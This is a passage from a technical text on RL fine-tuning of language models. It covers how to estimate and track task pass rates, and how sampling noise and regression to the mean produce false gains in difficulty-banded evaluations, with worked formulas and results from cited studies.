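The most direct way to keep the difficulty levels current is to run new rollouts on every candidate task before each update. Liu and colleagues put the extra time at about 45 hours on an A100 GPU, for three passes over 150,000 samples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most developers therefore try to estimate current pass rates from rollouts already generated during training. For example, if the policy solved a task in 3 of 8 rollouts on its first visit and 6 of 8 on its second, the task's observed pass rate rose from 37.5% to 75%.

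The simplest estimate is the result of the latest visit, 6/8 = 0.75. It responds immediately to change, but it rests on only eight rollouts. It also stays at 0.75 until the third visit, which can be a long wait on a large dataset, however much the policy changes in between. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Normalization* that a policy may improve substantially during one pass through the data, leaving the stored figure stale before the task's next visit.

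*DRIFT* smooths such results with its moving average

p = α · p_past + (1 − α) · p_now

because pass rates from 8 or 16 rollouts fluctuate even when the model is fixed. With α = 0.5, the example gives 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.56. A larger α makes the estimate steadier but lengthens its lag.

Bayesian updating also records how much evidence supports each estimate. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each task's pass rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Both start at 1, which makes all pass rates equally likely. After s successes in k rollouts, the method adds s to a and k − s to b, and the mean estimate is a/(a + b). In the example, the first visit gives a = 4 and b = 6, so the mean is 0.40. The second gives a = 10 and b = 8, which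 raises the mean to 0.56.

This simple count treats old rollouts as if the current policy had produced them. Qu and colleagues therefore shrink the old evidence at each update by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

a ← λa + (1 − λ)a₀ + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ)b₀ + k − s

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. With λ = 0.5, the second visit gives a = 8.5 and b = 5.5, and the mean rises to 0.61. To choose tasks, the method draws a random value from each task's distribution and takes the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5. Tasks with little evidence have wide distributions, so they sometimes get a turn.

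Qu and colleagues prove that if the true pass rate moves by at most δ per step, the estimate's error after an update is, with a stated probability, less than λ(previous error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η, where η allows for the limited number of rollouts. But over repeated updates this bound settles above 0.5, and a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The experiments are better evidence. The rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates was above 0.5 in mathematics, planning and geometry tasks, and it rose during training. It fell when the researchers stopped updating the estimates.

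*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the Bayesian method's discounted Beta estimate equals a moving average in which a new observation gets the weight 1/(ρN + 1). Here N is the effective number of past observations and ρ is the share of them that the method retains, which it adjusts to how far the policy has moved. With N = 10, the weight is 1/11 if the method keeps everything and 1/6 if it keeps half. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) reports that a fixed λ causes persistently high errors because it discards evidence at the same rate however much an update changed the policy. It instead tracks the log-odds of each pass rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

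Importance weighting takes a different approach, asking how likely the current policy would be to produce each old rollout. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, store past rollouts along with the probability that the policy of the time gave to each token. For stored rollout k, they compute the weight

w_k = exp( clip( Σ_t [log π_now(token t) − log π_old(token t)], −c, c ) )

and then estimate the task's current difficulty as

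d = Σ_k w_k(1 − r_k) / Σ_k w_k

where r_k is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. Each π is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The clip keeps the sum between −c and c, so that no rollout gets an extreme weight. They set c to 4, which limits weights to between about 0.02 and 55.

Suppose only the first visit's rollouts are stored, three correct and five wrong. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce each correct rollout and 0.4 times as likely to produce each wrong one, the estimated difficulty is (5 × 0.4)/(3 × 2 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.25. The estimated pass rate has risen from 0.375 to 0.75 with no new rollouts.

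When the policy has changed a lot, one or two rollouts may carry nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size, (Σw_k)²/Σw_k², which is 5 in the example. If it is below 3, they discard the estimate and predict the difficulty from similar problems. About 89% of tasks passed this test. If all the stored rollouts are wrong, however, d equals 1 whatever the weights are, so a task that the policy has only recently learned to solve keeps the maximum difficulty until it is sampled again.

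### How accurate the estimates are

Zhou and colleagues compared their importance-weighting estimator with five existing kinds while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The existing kinds were based on the previous failure rate, Bayesian updating, similarity to problems with known results, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and the model's own rating of a problem's difficulty. They checked each estimate against the current policy's failure rate over eight new rollouts. Every existing method was off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two rollouts in eight, and the errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. Two separate sets of eight rollouts from the same policy differed by about 0.17, so much of the measured error would remain even with new rollouts. In a further test on 200 held-out problems, they used each estimator to select problems with an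 estimated pass rate of 0.5. The measured pass rates differed from 0.5 by an average of 0.19 for importance weighting, 0.28 for Bayesian updating and 0.17 for new rollouts.

Liu and colleagues found a different trend when they compared estimators along a GRPO run with the same base model. The average error of pass rates measured once before training rose from 0.116 early in the run to 0.151 late in it, but the error of Qu and colleagues' Bayesian method fell from 0.373 to 0.118 as evidence built up. The two studies used different data, and their references were not equally noisy. New rollouts had an error of only about 0.05 in Liu and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues also used a random draw from the Beta distribution as the Bayesian estimate, which adds noise that the mean would not have. Errors seem to grow when the policy changes faster than new evidence arrives and to shrink when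 the evidence keeps up.

Better tracking does reduce the number of rollouts needed to select tasks. Qu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to an average of 51.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 48.6% with random selection. DAPO's filter reached 52.0% but needed about four times as many rollouts. The effect on the final model is less clear. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with selection alone, the model trained on tasks chosen by their estimator scored 69.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model trained on tasks chosen by its own difficulty ratings got the same score, even though those tasks were almost as far from the target difficulty as randomly chosen ones. Random selection gave 67.4%, a gap that could be due to chance on 500 problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selecting by difficulty mainly speeds up training.

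### A perfect tracker would still follow a moving quantity

Tracking pass rates more accurately doesn't show whether the policy has improved. A moving band is defined by its tasks' current pass rates, so its accuracy would stay within the band's limits even with an error-free estimator.

Kim and colleagues trained a small network to predict the policy's pass rate on each task, then selected the tasks whose predictions were closest to a target. They tried targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and in each run accuracy on the training tasks stayed near the target. On a separate mathematics benchmark, the 0.5 run did best and the 0.1 run did worst, while the 0.9 run improved fastest at first and then levelled off. Training accuracy reflected the chosen target, and ranking the runs by it would have put the 0.9 run first.

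People assigned the MATH dataset's difficulty levels, which run from 1 to 5. These levels don't depend on the policy in training, so they can show whether the selected tasks changed. As the policy improved, the average level of the selected problems rose, while in a run without selection the average stayed constant. The tracker had kept the policy's success rate steady by giving it harder problems.

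The error in an old pass-rate estimate can measure a model's progress. At step 5,500 of the fixed curriculum, the ratings from before training understated the policy's pass rate on the next 500 problems by about 0.16. A system choosing its next batch should correct that error, but apart from sampling noise, the error is also the policy's improvement on those problems since training began. If a tracker overwrites each old rating with a current one and nobody has kept the earlier results for each task, that improvement can no longer be calculated from the training records.

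## False gains and losses from too few rollouts

Frozen bands keep the tasks the same across checkpoints, but the comparison can still be biased. A developer often runs the starting policy on every task, sorts the tasks into bands by the results, and uses the same results as the baseline for later checkpoints. A task with unlucky rollouts is more likely to land in the hard band, and its baseline is then too low. Its next rollouts will usually be less unlucky, so measured accuracy on hard tasks rises even if the policy has not changed.

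### The error in a measured pass rate

If a policy passes a task with probability p and its rollouts are independent, the fraction of G rollouts that pass has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G). Roughly two thirds of measured pass rates fall within one standard error of the true pass rate.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
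| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.027 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of about 0.17 between two sets of eight rollouts from the same policy, which is consistent with these figures.

The formula misleads when every rollout fails, because a measured rate of 0 gives an error of 0. A model with a true pass rate of 0.31 on a task still fails eight times in a row about 5% of the time. For 128 failures in a row, the pass rate that gives the same 5% chance is 0.023, as Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantom Gains*, an audit of models trained on their own outputs. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a set of problems that a model had failed in all of 128 rollouts. In 128 new rollouts, the same model solved about 19% of them at least once.

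An average over many tasks is much more precise than a single task's pass rate. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) show that a benchmark score from n tasks with G rollouts each has variance

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nG) + σ²/n

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the tasks' true pass rates. The first term comes from luck in the rollouts and shrinks as either n or G grows. The second comes from the choice of tasks, so more rollouts don't reduce it, but it doesn't matter when two checkpoints attempt one fixed set. This precision depends on lucky and unlucky errors cancelling out, which they no longer do once the developer has sorted the tasks by their measured results.

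### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the resulting drift regression to the mean. To calculate its size, let a Beta distribution with parameters α and β describe the true pass rates in the pool. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the chance of k passes in G rollouts is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(G−k). Multiplying the two gives the distribution of true pass rates among tasks that passed exactly k times. As in Qu and colleagues' method, this adds the k passes to α and the G − k failures to β. The mean of the result is the pass rate to expect on fresh rollouts:

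(α + k)/(α + β + G)

This is a weighted average of the measured rate k/G and the pool's mean α/(α + β), with weight G/(α + β + G) on the measured rate. The pool's mean therefore gets more weight when there are fewer rollouts.

With α = β = 1, all true pass rates are equally common, and eight rollouts give an expected fresh rate of (k + 1)/10. Tasks at 0 of 8 average 0.10 on a second test, and tasks at 8 of 8 average 0.90. If the bands divide at 1/3 and 2/3, an unchanged policy gives these results on the hard band:

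| Rollouts per task | First mean | Second mean | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.200 | +0.075 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.176 | +0.020 |
| 128 | 0.164 | 0.169 | +0.005 |

The easy band shows an equal false loss, while the medium band and the whole pool don't change. Even if training taught the policy nothing, a developer could report that the policy had gained 7.5 percentage points on hard tasks and lost 7.5 on easy ones. Adding tasks doesn't correct this error. With 200 tasks in the hard band, the second mean has a standard error of only about 0.9 points, so the false gain would look well established.

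The errors depend on the pool. If α = 4 and β = 1, the pool's mean is 0.8 and a task at 4 of 8 averages 0.62 on its second test, so the medium band also seems to improve. The uniform distribution exaggerates the effect in pools with many nearly impossible tasks. It predicts that if a model has failed each of a set of problems 128 times, it would solve half of them at least once in the next 128 rollouts, compared with 19% in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*.

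Zhang and Long (2026) measured the effect in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, a reanalysis of a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills" (folders of instructions). Each agent attempted each task up to three times per condition. Where an agent scored at least 80% without skills, adding them seemed to lower its score by 16.1 points. When Zhang and Long used some runs to select these cases and others to score them, the loss was 0.5 points (95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1). An agent with a true pass rate of 0.7 passes three baseline runs in a row about a third of the time, and its next score will then probably look like a decline.

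Comparisons between model versions show a similar pattern, though other causes contribute to it. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten rollouts per question. Of the 454 questions that the older model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by Cacioli's criterion and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression towards the middle. But a pass rate near zero can barely fall, and Cacioli had excluded questions that both models always failed or always passed, so any remaining question that the older model always failed had to show a higher pass rate for the newer one.

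### How often two labellings agree

Sampling noise also affects which tasks count as hard. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, prompted by a report from Chen, He and Zhao that some hard problems resist reinforcement learning even though the policy occasionally solves them. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 1,023 problems from the MATH dataset, using five random seeds. A problem counted as hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They compared pairs of labellings by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of problems hard in both divided by the number hard in at least one. The overlap is 1 when the two sets are identical.

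With N rollouts, a problem gets the hard label if it passes at most 0.1 × N times, rounded down to a whole number. Write q_N(p) for the chance of this when the true pass rate is p. With eight rollouts, only a problem with no passes qualifies. A problem whose true rate is exactly 0.1 then gets the label 43% of the time, so two labellings disagree about it almost half the time. Over the whole pool, the predicted overlap is

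J_N = ∫ q_N(p)² dF(p) / ∫ [2q_N(p) − q_N(p)²] dF(p)

where F is the distribution of true pass rates. The numerator is the expected share of problems that are hard in both labellings, and the denominator is the share that are hard in at least one. Chakma and colleagues estimated F from 128 rollouts per problem, using a method that allows for the noise in those measurements. The raw pass rates are more spread out than the true ones and would have made the labels look too repeatable.

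| Rollouts per problem | Predicted overlap | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.632 | |
| 16 | 0.727 | |
| 32 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| 40 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 128 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The rows for 40 and 64 are the best test of the formula, because Chakma and colleagues recorded those predictions before generating the rollouts. Both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. At eight rollouts, a common group size in training, more than a third of the problems labelled hard in one labelling would not be labelled hard in the other.

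High overall reliability can hide false gains and losses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a reliability of 94% to 96% for pass rates on individual grading criteria, measured with eight rollouts, but only about 71% for the criteria with uncertain outcomes. Criteria that the model nearly always meets or nearly always misses raise the overall figure because they are easy to measure consistently.

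Much of the apparent difference between training runs was also sampling noise. With 32 rollouts per problem, the overlap between labellings from separately trained models was 0.751, close to the 0.798 between two labellings of the same model.

### One deep pass or several shallow ones

A developer with 128 rollouts per problem can pool them into one estimate, or divide them into four blocks of 32 and label a problem hard only if it falls below the cutoff in all four. Chakma and colleagues found that pooling was more repeatable, with an overlap of 0.877 compared with 0.791 for the four blocks. A problem just below the cutoff has a good chance of landing above it in at least one block, so each additional block removes more problems that belong in the hard set.

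Chen, He and Zhao's rule combined labels from five training runs in this way. It also removed any problem that earned no reward in at least one of the runs. The rule selected 74 of 292 candidate problems, whereas applying it to a single run selected between 145 and 150. Removing only problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. Of the 218 problems that the original rule removed for lack of reward, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later rollouts. The model did learn the supposedly unlearnable problems more slowly, with rewards rising at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

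### Choosing the number of rollouts

Developers can use the same formula to choose the number of rollouts. They choose a cutoff and a target overlap, estimate the distribution of true pass rates from a pilot measurement, calculate J_N for a range of N, and take the smallest N from which the overlap stays above the target. The overlap can reach the target and then fall below it again as N grows, because the cutoff must be a whole number of passes. For example, the cutoff is one pass for both 10 rollouts (a rate of 10%) and 19 rollouts (about 5%), and the predicted overlap falls from 0.742 to 0.723 although the number of rollouts nearly doubles.

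For this model and dataset, an overlap of 0.80 needs about 40 rollouts per problem. An overlap of 0.90 would need 242 and one of 0.95 would need 2,111, although both figures extrapolate well beyond the 128 rollouts used to estimate F. A pool with few problems near the cutoff would need fewer rollouts. The developer should repeat the calculation as training moves pass rates towards or away from the cutoff.

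Unreliable labels may do little harm to training itself. Chakma and colleagues tried two versions of the hard set, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, a difference too small for the experiment to measure reliably.

### Separate rollouts for the bands and the baseline

Unreliable labels don't bias a comparison if the developer uses one set of rollouts to assign the bands and another to measure the baseline. The luck that put a task in its band then doesn't affect its baseline, so the expected change for an unchanged policy is zero in every band. The labels may still be hard for anyone else to reproduce.

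Measuring the baseline separately requires a second set of rollouts, though the first set, used to select the problems, can be small. Xu and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 10,999 MATH problems and kept 1,163 with pass rates near one half. They then generated 128 new rollouts for each of these problems as the baseline. The mean pass rate was 0.522 in the first measurement and 0.552 in the second, with no training in between. If they had used the first measurement as the baseline, the model would have started with an apparent gain of three percentage points.

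A developer who can't run more rollouts can split the existing ones in half instead. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used a similar split in *The Illusion of Robustness*, which examines how irrelevant text in front of a question changes a model's answers. They ranked questions by the damage in one set of samples and measured the damage to the worst tenth in another. A developer can also swap the two halves and average the results, so that every rollout contributes to the baseline. But the bands are still based on half as many rollouts, which makes them less reliable. Studies that compare several training runs need a separate baseline for each side of the comparison. Duan (2026) found in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* that agreement between runs fell somewhat when each side had its own.

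### Shrinkage and wider bands

The developer can correct the baseline without extra rollouts by using shrinkage, which replaces each task's baseline k/G with (α + k)/(α + β + G), the pass rate to expect on fresh rollouts. In the uniform example, this raises the hard band's baseline from 0.125 to 0.200, and the false gain disappears. Only the measurement that determined the bands needs this correction, because shrinking the later result too would bring back part of the error.

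Shrinkage works only if α and β suit the pool. If the policy can never solve some tasks, the uniform distribution still gives them a baseline of 0.10 after eight failures, and an unchanged policy will seem to lose ten points on them. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) shows more generally that shrinkage reduces squared error over a middle range of pass rates but can increase it near 0 and 1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a related correction on systems that keep whichever new instructions score best. The correction removed most of the average overstatement in the reported gains, but errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points remained in individual settings. The paper recommends reporting a score from separate data.

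Wider bands reduce the error but give less detail. In the uniform example with eight rollouts, the false gain is 10 points for a band of tasks with 0 passes, 7.5 points for 0 to 2 passes, 5 points for 0 to 4, and zero for the whole pool.

Leaving a gap between bands prevents a different error, in which tasks near a cutoff change category by chance. When Xu and colleagues counted how many problems their model had learned or lost, they found a median of 10 false gains and 8 false losses over four checkpoints when the model had not changed. Treating problems with a baseline pass rate between 0.41 and 0.59 as undecided brought both counts to zero but set aside 325 of the 1,163 problems. A gap also does not prevent regression to the mean in the bands on either side if the same rollouts are used to select tasks and measure their baselines.

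### Measuring an unchanged checkpoint twice

A null test shows how much false change a measurement procedure produces. The developer evaluates one checkpoint twice, treats the second evaluation as if it came from a trained model, and runs the full analysis. Any gain or loss beyond ordinary sampling error is then caused by a fault in the procedure.

Xu and colleagues used this test on a statistic that measures the share of previously unsolved problems a model can now solve. Qwen3-8B had failed all 128 rollouts on each of 25 competition problems. In another 128 rollouts per problem, without any training, it solved seven of them at least once, a false gain of 28%. Each of the seven had exactly one correct rollout, so requiring at least two would have reduced the false rate to zero in this comparison. But across all pairs of eleven evaluations of the untrained model, the false rate under that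 requirement was 5.8%. One of the self-training methods they studied scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain if the false rate were assumed to be zero.

A single null test is not enough to estimate the false rate. When Xu and colleagues used only four of the eleven evaluations, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. With nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the estimate from all eleven. That agreement overstates how reliable nine evaluations are, because any nine share most of their data with the full set.

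The team's dedicated null runs cost about $340 of the study's $3,171. Many of the repeated evaluations cost nothing extra, because each training experiment began by measuring the same untrained model. Pooling all eleven evaluations gave 1,408 baseline rollouts per problem. When the team held out each evaluation in turn and compared it with the rest, a statistical test found no false gains. The same test could still detect real improvement, finding gains on 36 of 60 problems after training on a stronger model's solutions.

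Simulating the second evaluation from the binomial formula takes less compute than running it, and for sampled rollouts the simulation came close to the measured error. But it can't reveal faults in the evaluation software. When Qwen3-8B always generated its most likely next token, the formula predicted no changes between two evaluations, yet the verdict changed on 7.5% of 200 problems. Most of these changes came from how the server batched requests.

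For average accuracy in a frozen band, the null test also supplies the correction. If the first evaluation set the bands, subtracting the null gain from the trained model's gain gives

(later − first) − (second − first) = later − second

which is the result of using separate rollouts for the baseline. The subtraction doesn't work for counts of newly solved problems, because the number of false cases depends on how many problems have really changed.

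### Banding by the final checkpoint

Some analyses sort tasks by the final checkpoint's results and then check how the starting policy did on them. Tasks in the final hard band had unlucky final rollouts on average, so an unchanged policy appears to get worse on hard tasks and better on easy ones. With the uniform distribution and eight rollouts, the hard band's measured pass rate falls from 0.200 to 0.125, the exact reverse of the earlier error. Selecting tasks by their later successes also inflates the later result. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) singles out 19 competition problems that a starting model failed in all 16 attempts, but solved at least once when a version trained with reinforcement learning chose about 4% of its tokens. With this help, the model solved 15 of the 19 only once or twice in 16 attempts, so its measured pass rate on them is probably too high.

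Fresh rollouts at the final checkpoint remove this error, but the bands still depend on what the policy learned. Suppose two tasks start with a pass rate of 0.3, and one rises to 0.7 while the other doesn't change. Banding by starting pass rate puts both in the hard band, which shows an average gain of 0.2. Banding by final pass rate puts the improved task in the easy band, so hard tasks show no gain and easy tasks show a gain of 0.4.

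Sorting tasks by the combined results of both checkpoints, with equal numbers of rollouts from each, makes the noise cancel for an unchanged policy. But the bands then depend on the final checkpoint, so adding a third checkpoint to the comparison means redrawing them. Bands based on another model's rollouts don't need redrawing, and they share no sampling noise with either checkpoint.

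## Difficulty fixed by a reference policy

A developer can stop the bands from moving by taking them from a model that never changes. This model is the reference policy. Its pass rates serve as an anchor, which means a source of difficulty values that stays the same when the measured policy changes. If p_ref(x) is the reference's pass rate on task x, the task's difficulty is 1 − p_ref(x), and band b holds every task whose p_ref(x) lies between the limits l_b and u_b. The result for checkpoint t is

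A_b(t) = the mean of p_t(x) over the tasks x in band b

where p_t(x) is the checkpoint's own pass rate. The checkpoint has no influence on which tasks are in the band, so the bands are frozen.

### Setting up the reference

Besides choosing the model, the developer has to fix everything else that affects its pass rates, including the prompt wording, the rollout budget, the checker, and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The developer then runs many rollouts on every task, sorts the tasks into bands by pass rate, and saves the lists. From then on, every checkpoint attempts the same lists under one fixed set of conditions.

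Suppose a reference model solves the divisibility problem in 51 of 256 rollouts. Its pass rate is 0.20, so with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 the problem falls in the hard band. When the policy in training improves from three correct rollouts out of eight to seven out of eight, the problem stays in the hard band, and the improvement counts there.

Changing the checker can change the difficulty bands even if the model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted a response if any of its boxed answers matched the stored one. This lenient rule raised their starting model's score on every benchmark they used. A stricter rule would have put more problems in the hard band.

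The most readily available reference is the training run's initial checkpoint. Its bands separate tasks the policy could do before training from tasks it could not. Bands from an unrelated model can be used for several runs that start from different models. A larger model may solve tasks that the initial checkpoint never solves, so it can separate those tasks by difficulty. A policy with random weights has no training history that could favour some tasks over others.

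### The initial checkpoint as the reference

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, took their bands from the starting model. They generated 256 responses to each question in MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sorted the questions by the number of correct responses. Then they ran a version of the model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, again 256 times per question, and noted where each question now fell under the same limits. The result is a transition matrix like the one for cancer stages. Two of its six rows come to this:

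| Correct before training, out of 256 | Questions | Fell to a lower band | Stayed | Rose to a higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 18 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| 65–128 | 78 | 1 | 12 | 65 |

Average accuracy on the 500 questions rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share with at least one correct response in 256 hardly changed (97.2% before, 97.0% after). The 7,500 training questions showed the same pattern. The average pass rate rose by 36.6 percentage points in the 65–128 band and 24.7 points in the 17–64 band, but by only 0.6 points in the 1–4 band and 0.5 points where the starting model had never succeeded.

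The team used the same 256 responses to sort questions into difficulty bands and to measure the baseline, which creates false gains through regression to the mean, but with this many responses the error is tiny. If all true pass rates are equally common, a question with 96 correct responses would gain on average about 0.1 percentage points on a second test of the same model.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves the easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones. They argue that the hardest questions usually produce silent groups, so easier questions in the same batch determine the update, which may make the rare correct answer to a hard question even rarer. The gains clearly went to the easier questions, but the test set provides little evidence that the hardest ones got worse. A model with a true pass rate of 1/256 fails 256 new rollouts in a row 37% of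 the time, and one with a pass rate of 4/256 does so 2% of the time. If the 18 questions in the 1–4 band were spread evenly over those four counts, an unchanged model would get no correct answers on about 2.6 of them on average, compared with three for the trained model.

Because the bands were frozen, the team could reuse them to compare other kinds of training. Distillation trains a model to imitate the solutions of a stronger one. A public model distilled from about 800,000 responses by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved in every band, and its pass rate fell to zero on only two of the 18 questions. The team also distilled its own model, using only questions the starting model could already solve at least occasionally. This model's pass rate fell to zero on seven of the 18, and 10 of the 34 questions in the 5–16 band moved to a lower band. All three trained models attempted the same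 18 questions, so differences between the questions can't explain the different results.

### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Some studies divide problems into only two bands, those that the starting model solves at least once in a large number of rollouts and those that it never solves. This division is based on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k rollouts. For a problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 256, a problem with a pass rate of 0.27% has a 50% chance of being solved at least once, and one with a pass rate of 1% has a 92% chance.

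Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes over the data) and tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, MinervaMath (undergraduate science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). The starting model had failed 265 of these in all 256 rollouts. After two epochs, the policy solved 70 of the 265 (26%) at least once. Luck alone can produce a figure of this size, without any real expansion of what the model can do. In Xu and colleagues' null test, an untrained model "newly solved" 28% of the problems it had previously failed in every rollout, though the comparison is loose because the models, problems and rollout numbers differ.

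To separate luck from learning, Chen and colleagues used an exact test. Suppose a problem has no successes in one evaluation and c successes in the other. If its pass rate has not changed, all 512 rollouts are equally likely to be the correct ones, so the chance that all c fall in the later evaluation is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 0.5 for one success, 0.25 for two and 0.03 for five. The same calculation works in reverse for problems that leave the solvable set. By the last epoch, the counts were:

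| Correct rollouts in the successful evaluation | Problems that entered the set | Problems that left it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Because the test is symmetric, an unchanged policy would have equal expected numbers of problems entering and leaving in every row of this table. The observed numbers are far apart, so the policy did lose problems at the edge of its ability.

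The evidence for new abilities is weaker. If 30 problems had five successes in total, one of them would be expected to show all five in the later evaluation by chance, and only three problems entered with five or more. Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a different experiment. They updated the policy only on training problems with no success in eight rollouts, using an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, still learns from a group in which every rollout fails. Pass@256 then rose above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks.

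Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, also separated the two bands. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard MATH problems only and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 over all test problems fell during the longer run, but it rose steadily on the problems the starting model had never solved. Luck alone can produce a first rise from zero, but it doesn't grow with the number of training steps, so a rise that continues from checkpoint to checkpoint suggests real learning. This learning didn't show in the overall score because the policy was forgetting easier problems at the same time.

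The same study shows how results from the measured policy can influence an anchor. Before dividing the training problems into difficulty subsets, Nguyen and colleagues removed those that the final policy of an earlier training run had failed to solve. The hard subset therefore contained only problems that a trained policy had already solved, which would make hard problems look more learnable than they are. Training on the hard subsets still produced little improvement on them, so this bias does not explain the study's conclusion. In a study that reported large gains on hard tasks, the same filter could account for part of the result. To avoid this bias, the developer must fix the anchor without using results from the policies it will later be used to measure.

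### Eighteen runs from two starting models

Duan tested whether the starting model's pass rates predict which problems training will improve. The study includes eight training runs that began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of them published by different research groups. On most problems, each starting model made 256 attempts and each trained model made 64. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. There were 156 of these for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model.

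A weak prediction could mean that the predictor is poor or that the gains themselves are mostly random. Duan therefore estimated how well any predictor could do. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all runs is

R = 2r/(1 + r)

and no predictor fixed before training can be expected to correlate with that average more strongly than √R. For instance, r = 0.68 gives R = 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90. The ceilings for independent runs were in fact 0.89 and 0.90. Runs from different groups, with different algorithms, largely improved the same problems.

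Those ceilings were somewhat too high because all the runs shared one baseline, and its sampling errors made the runs' gains look more alike. With separate baseline rollouts for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, which is still strong agreement.

The agreement did not extend from one starting model to the other. On 152 problems that both models solved sometimes but no more than half the time, the average gains of the two groups of runs correlated at only 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42). A developer who uses one model's bands to study another therefore can't assume that training will improve the same tasks in both. Some of the difference may arise because the DeepSeek model could write up to 31,744 tokens per rollout and the Qwen model only 3,072. The correlation also compares gains, not difficulty rankings, and two models could rank problems similarly by difficulty but improve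 on different ones.

A larger model's pass rate predicted the gains better than the starting model's own pass rate did. In each case, Duan used a larger model with 7 billion parameters from the same family as the starting model.

| Correlation with the average gain | DeepSeek starting model | Qwen starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |

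The comparison is a little unfair to the starting model because its pass rates on these problems all lie between zero and about 10%, and a quantity that varies so little is less likely to correlate with anything. The larger model's pass rates could vary more, and Duan interprets them as a measure of whether models of that family can solve the problem at all. Even so, the best predictors explained only 30% and 24% of the variation in gains that was predictable in principle.

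The initial checkpoint's pass rate is a better predictor of a problem's accuracy after training. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation between the two was 0.57 among problems it rarely solved at the start and 0.90 among those it solved more than half the time. In the latter group, the starting pass rate had a correlation of −0.79 with the gain, because a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 has little room to improve. Difficulty bands based on the initial checkpoint therefore mostly keep the tasks in a sensible order, but a small gain in the easy band may only mean that the policy was already close to the maximum.

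Some of the apparent difficulty came from answer formatting. The Qwen starting model often stopped without putting a final answer in a box, and the checker marked those attempts wrong. Reinforcement learning corrects this quickly. Duan therefore left out problems on which more than a quarter of the starting model's attempts had no final answer, which reduced the set from 395 problems to 249. The gains shared by all runs accounted for 87% of the variation in a single run on the full set and 36% on the reduced set. An analyst who kept all 395 problems might have concluded that training made the model much better at hard mathematics, when some of the gain came from finishing the answer properly.

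### Questions written to suit the solver

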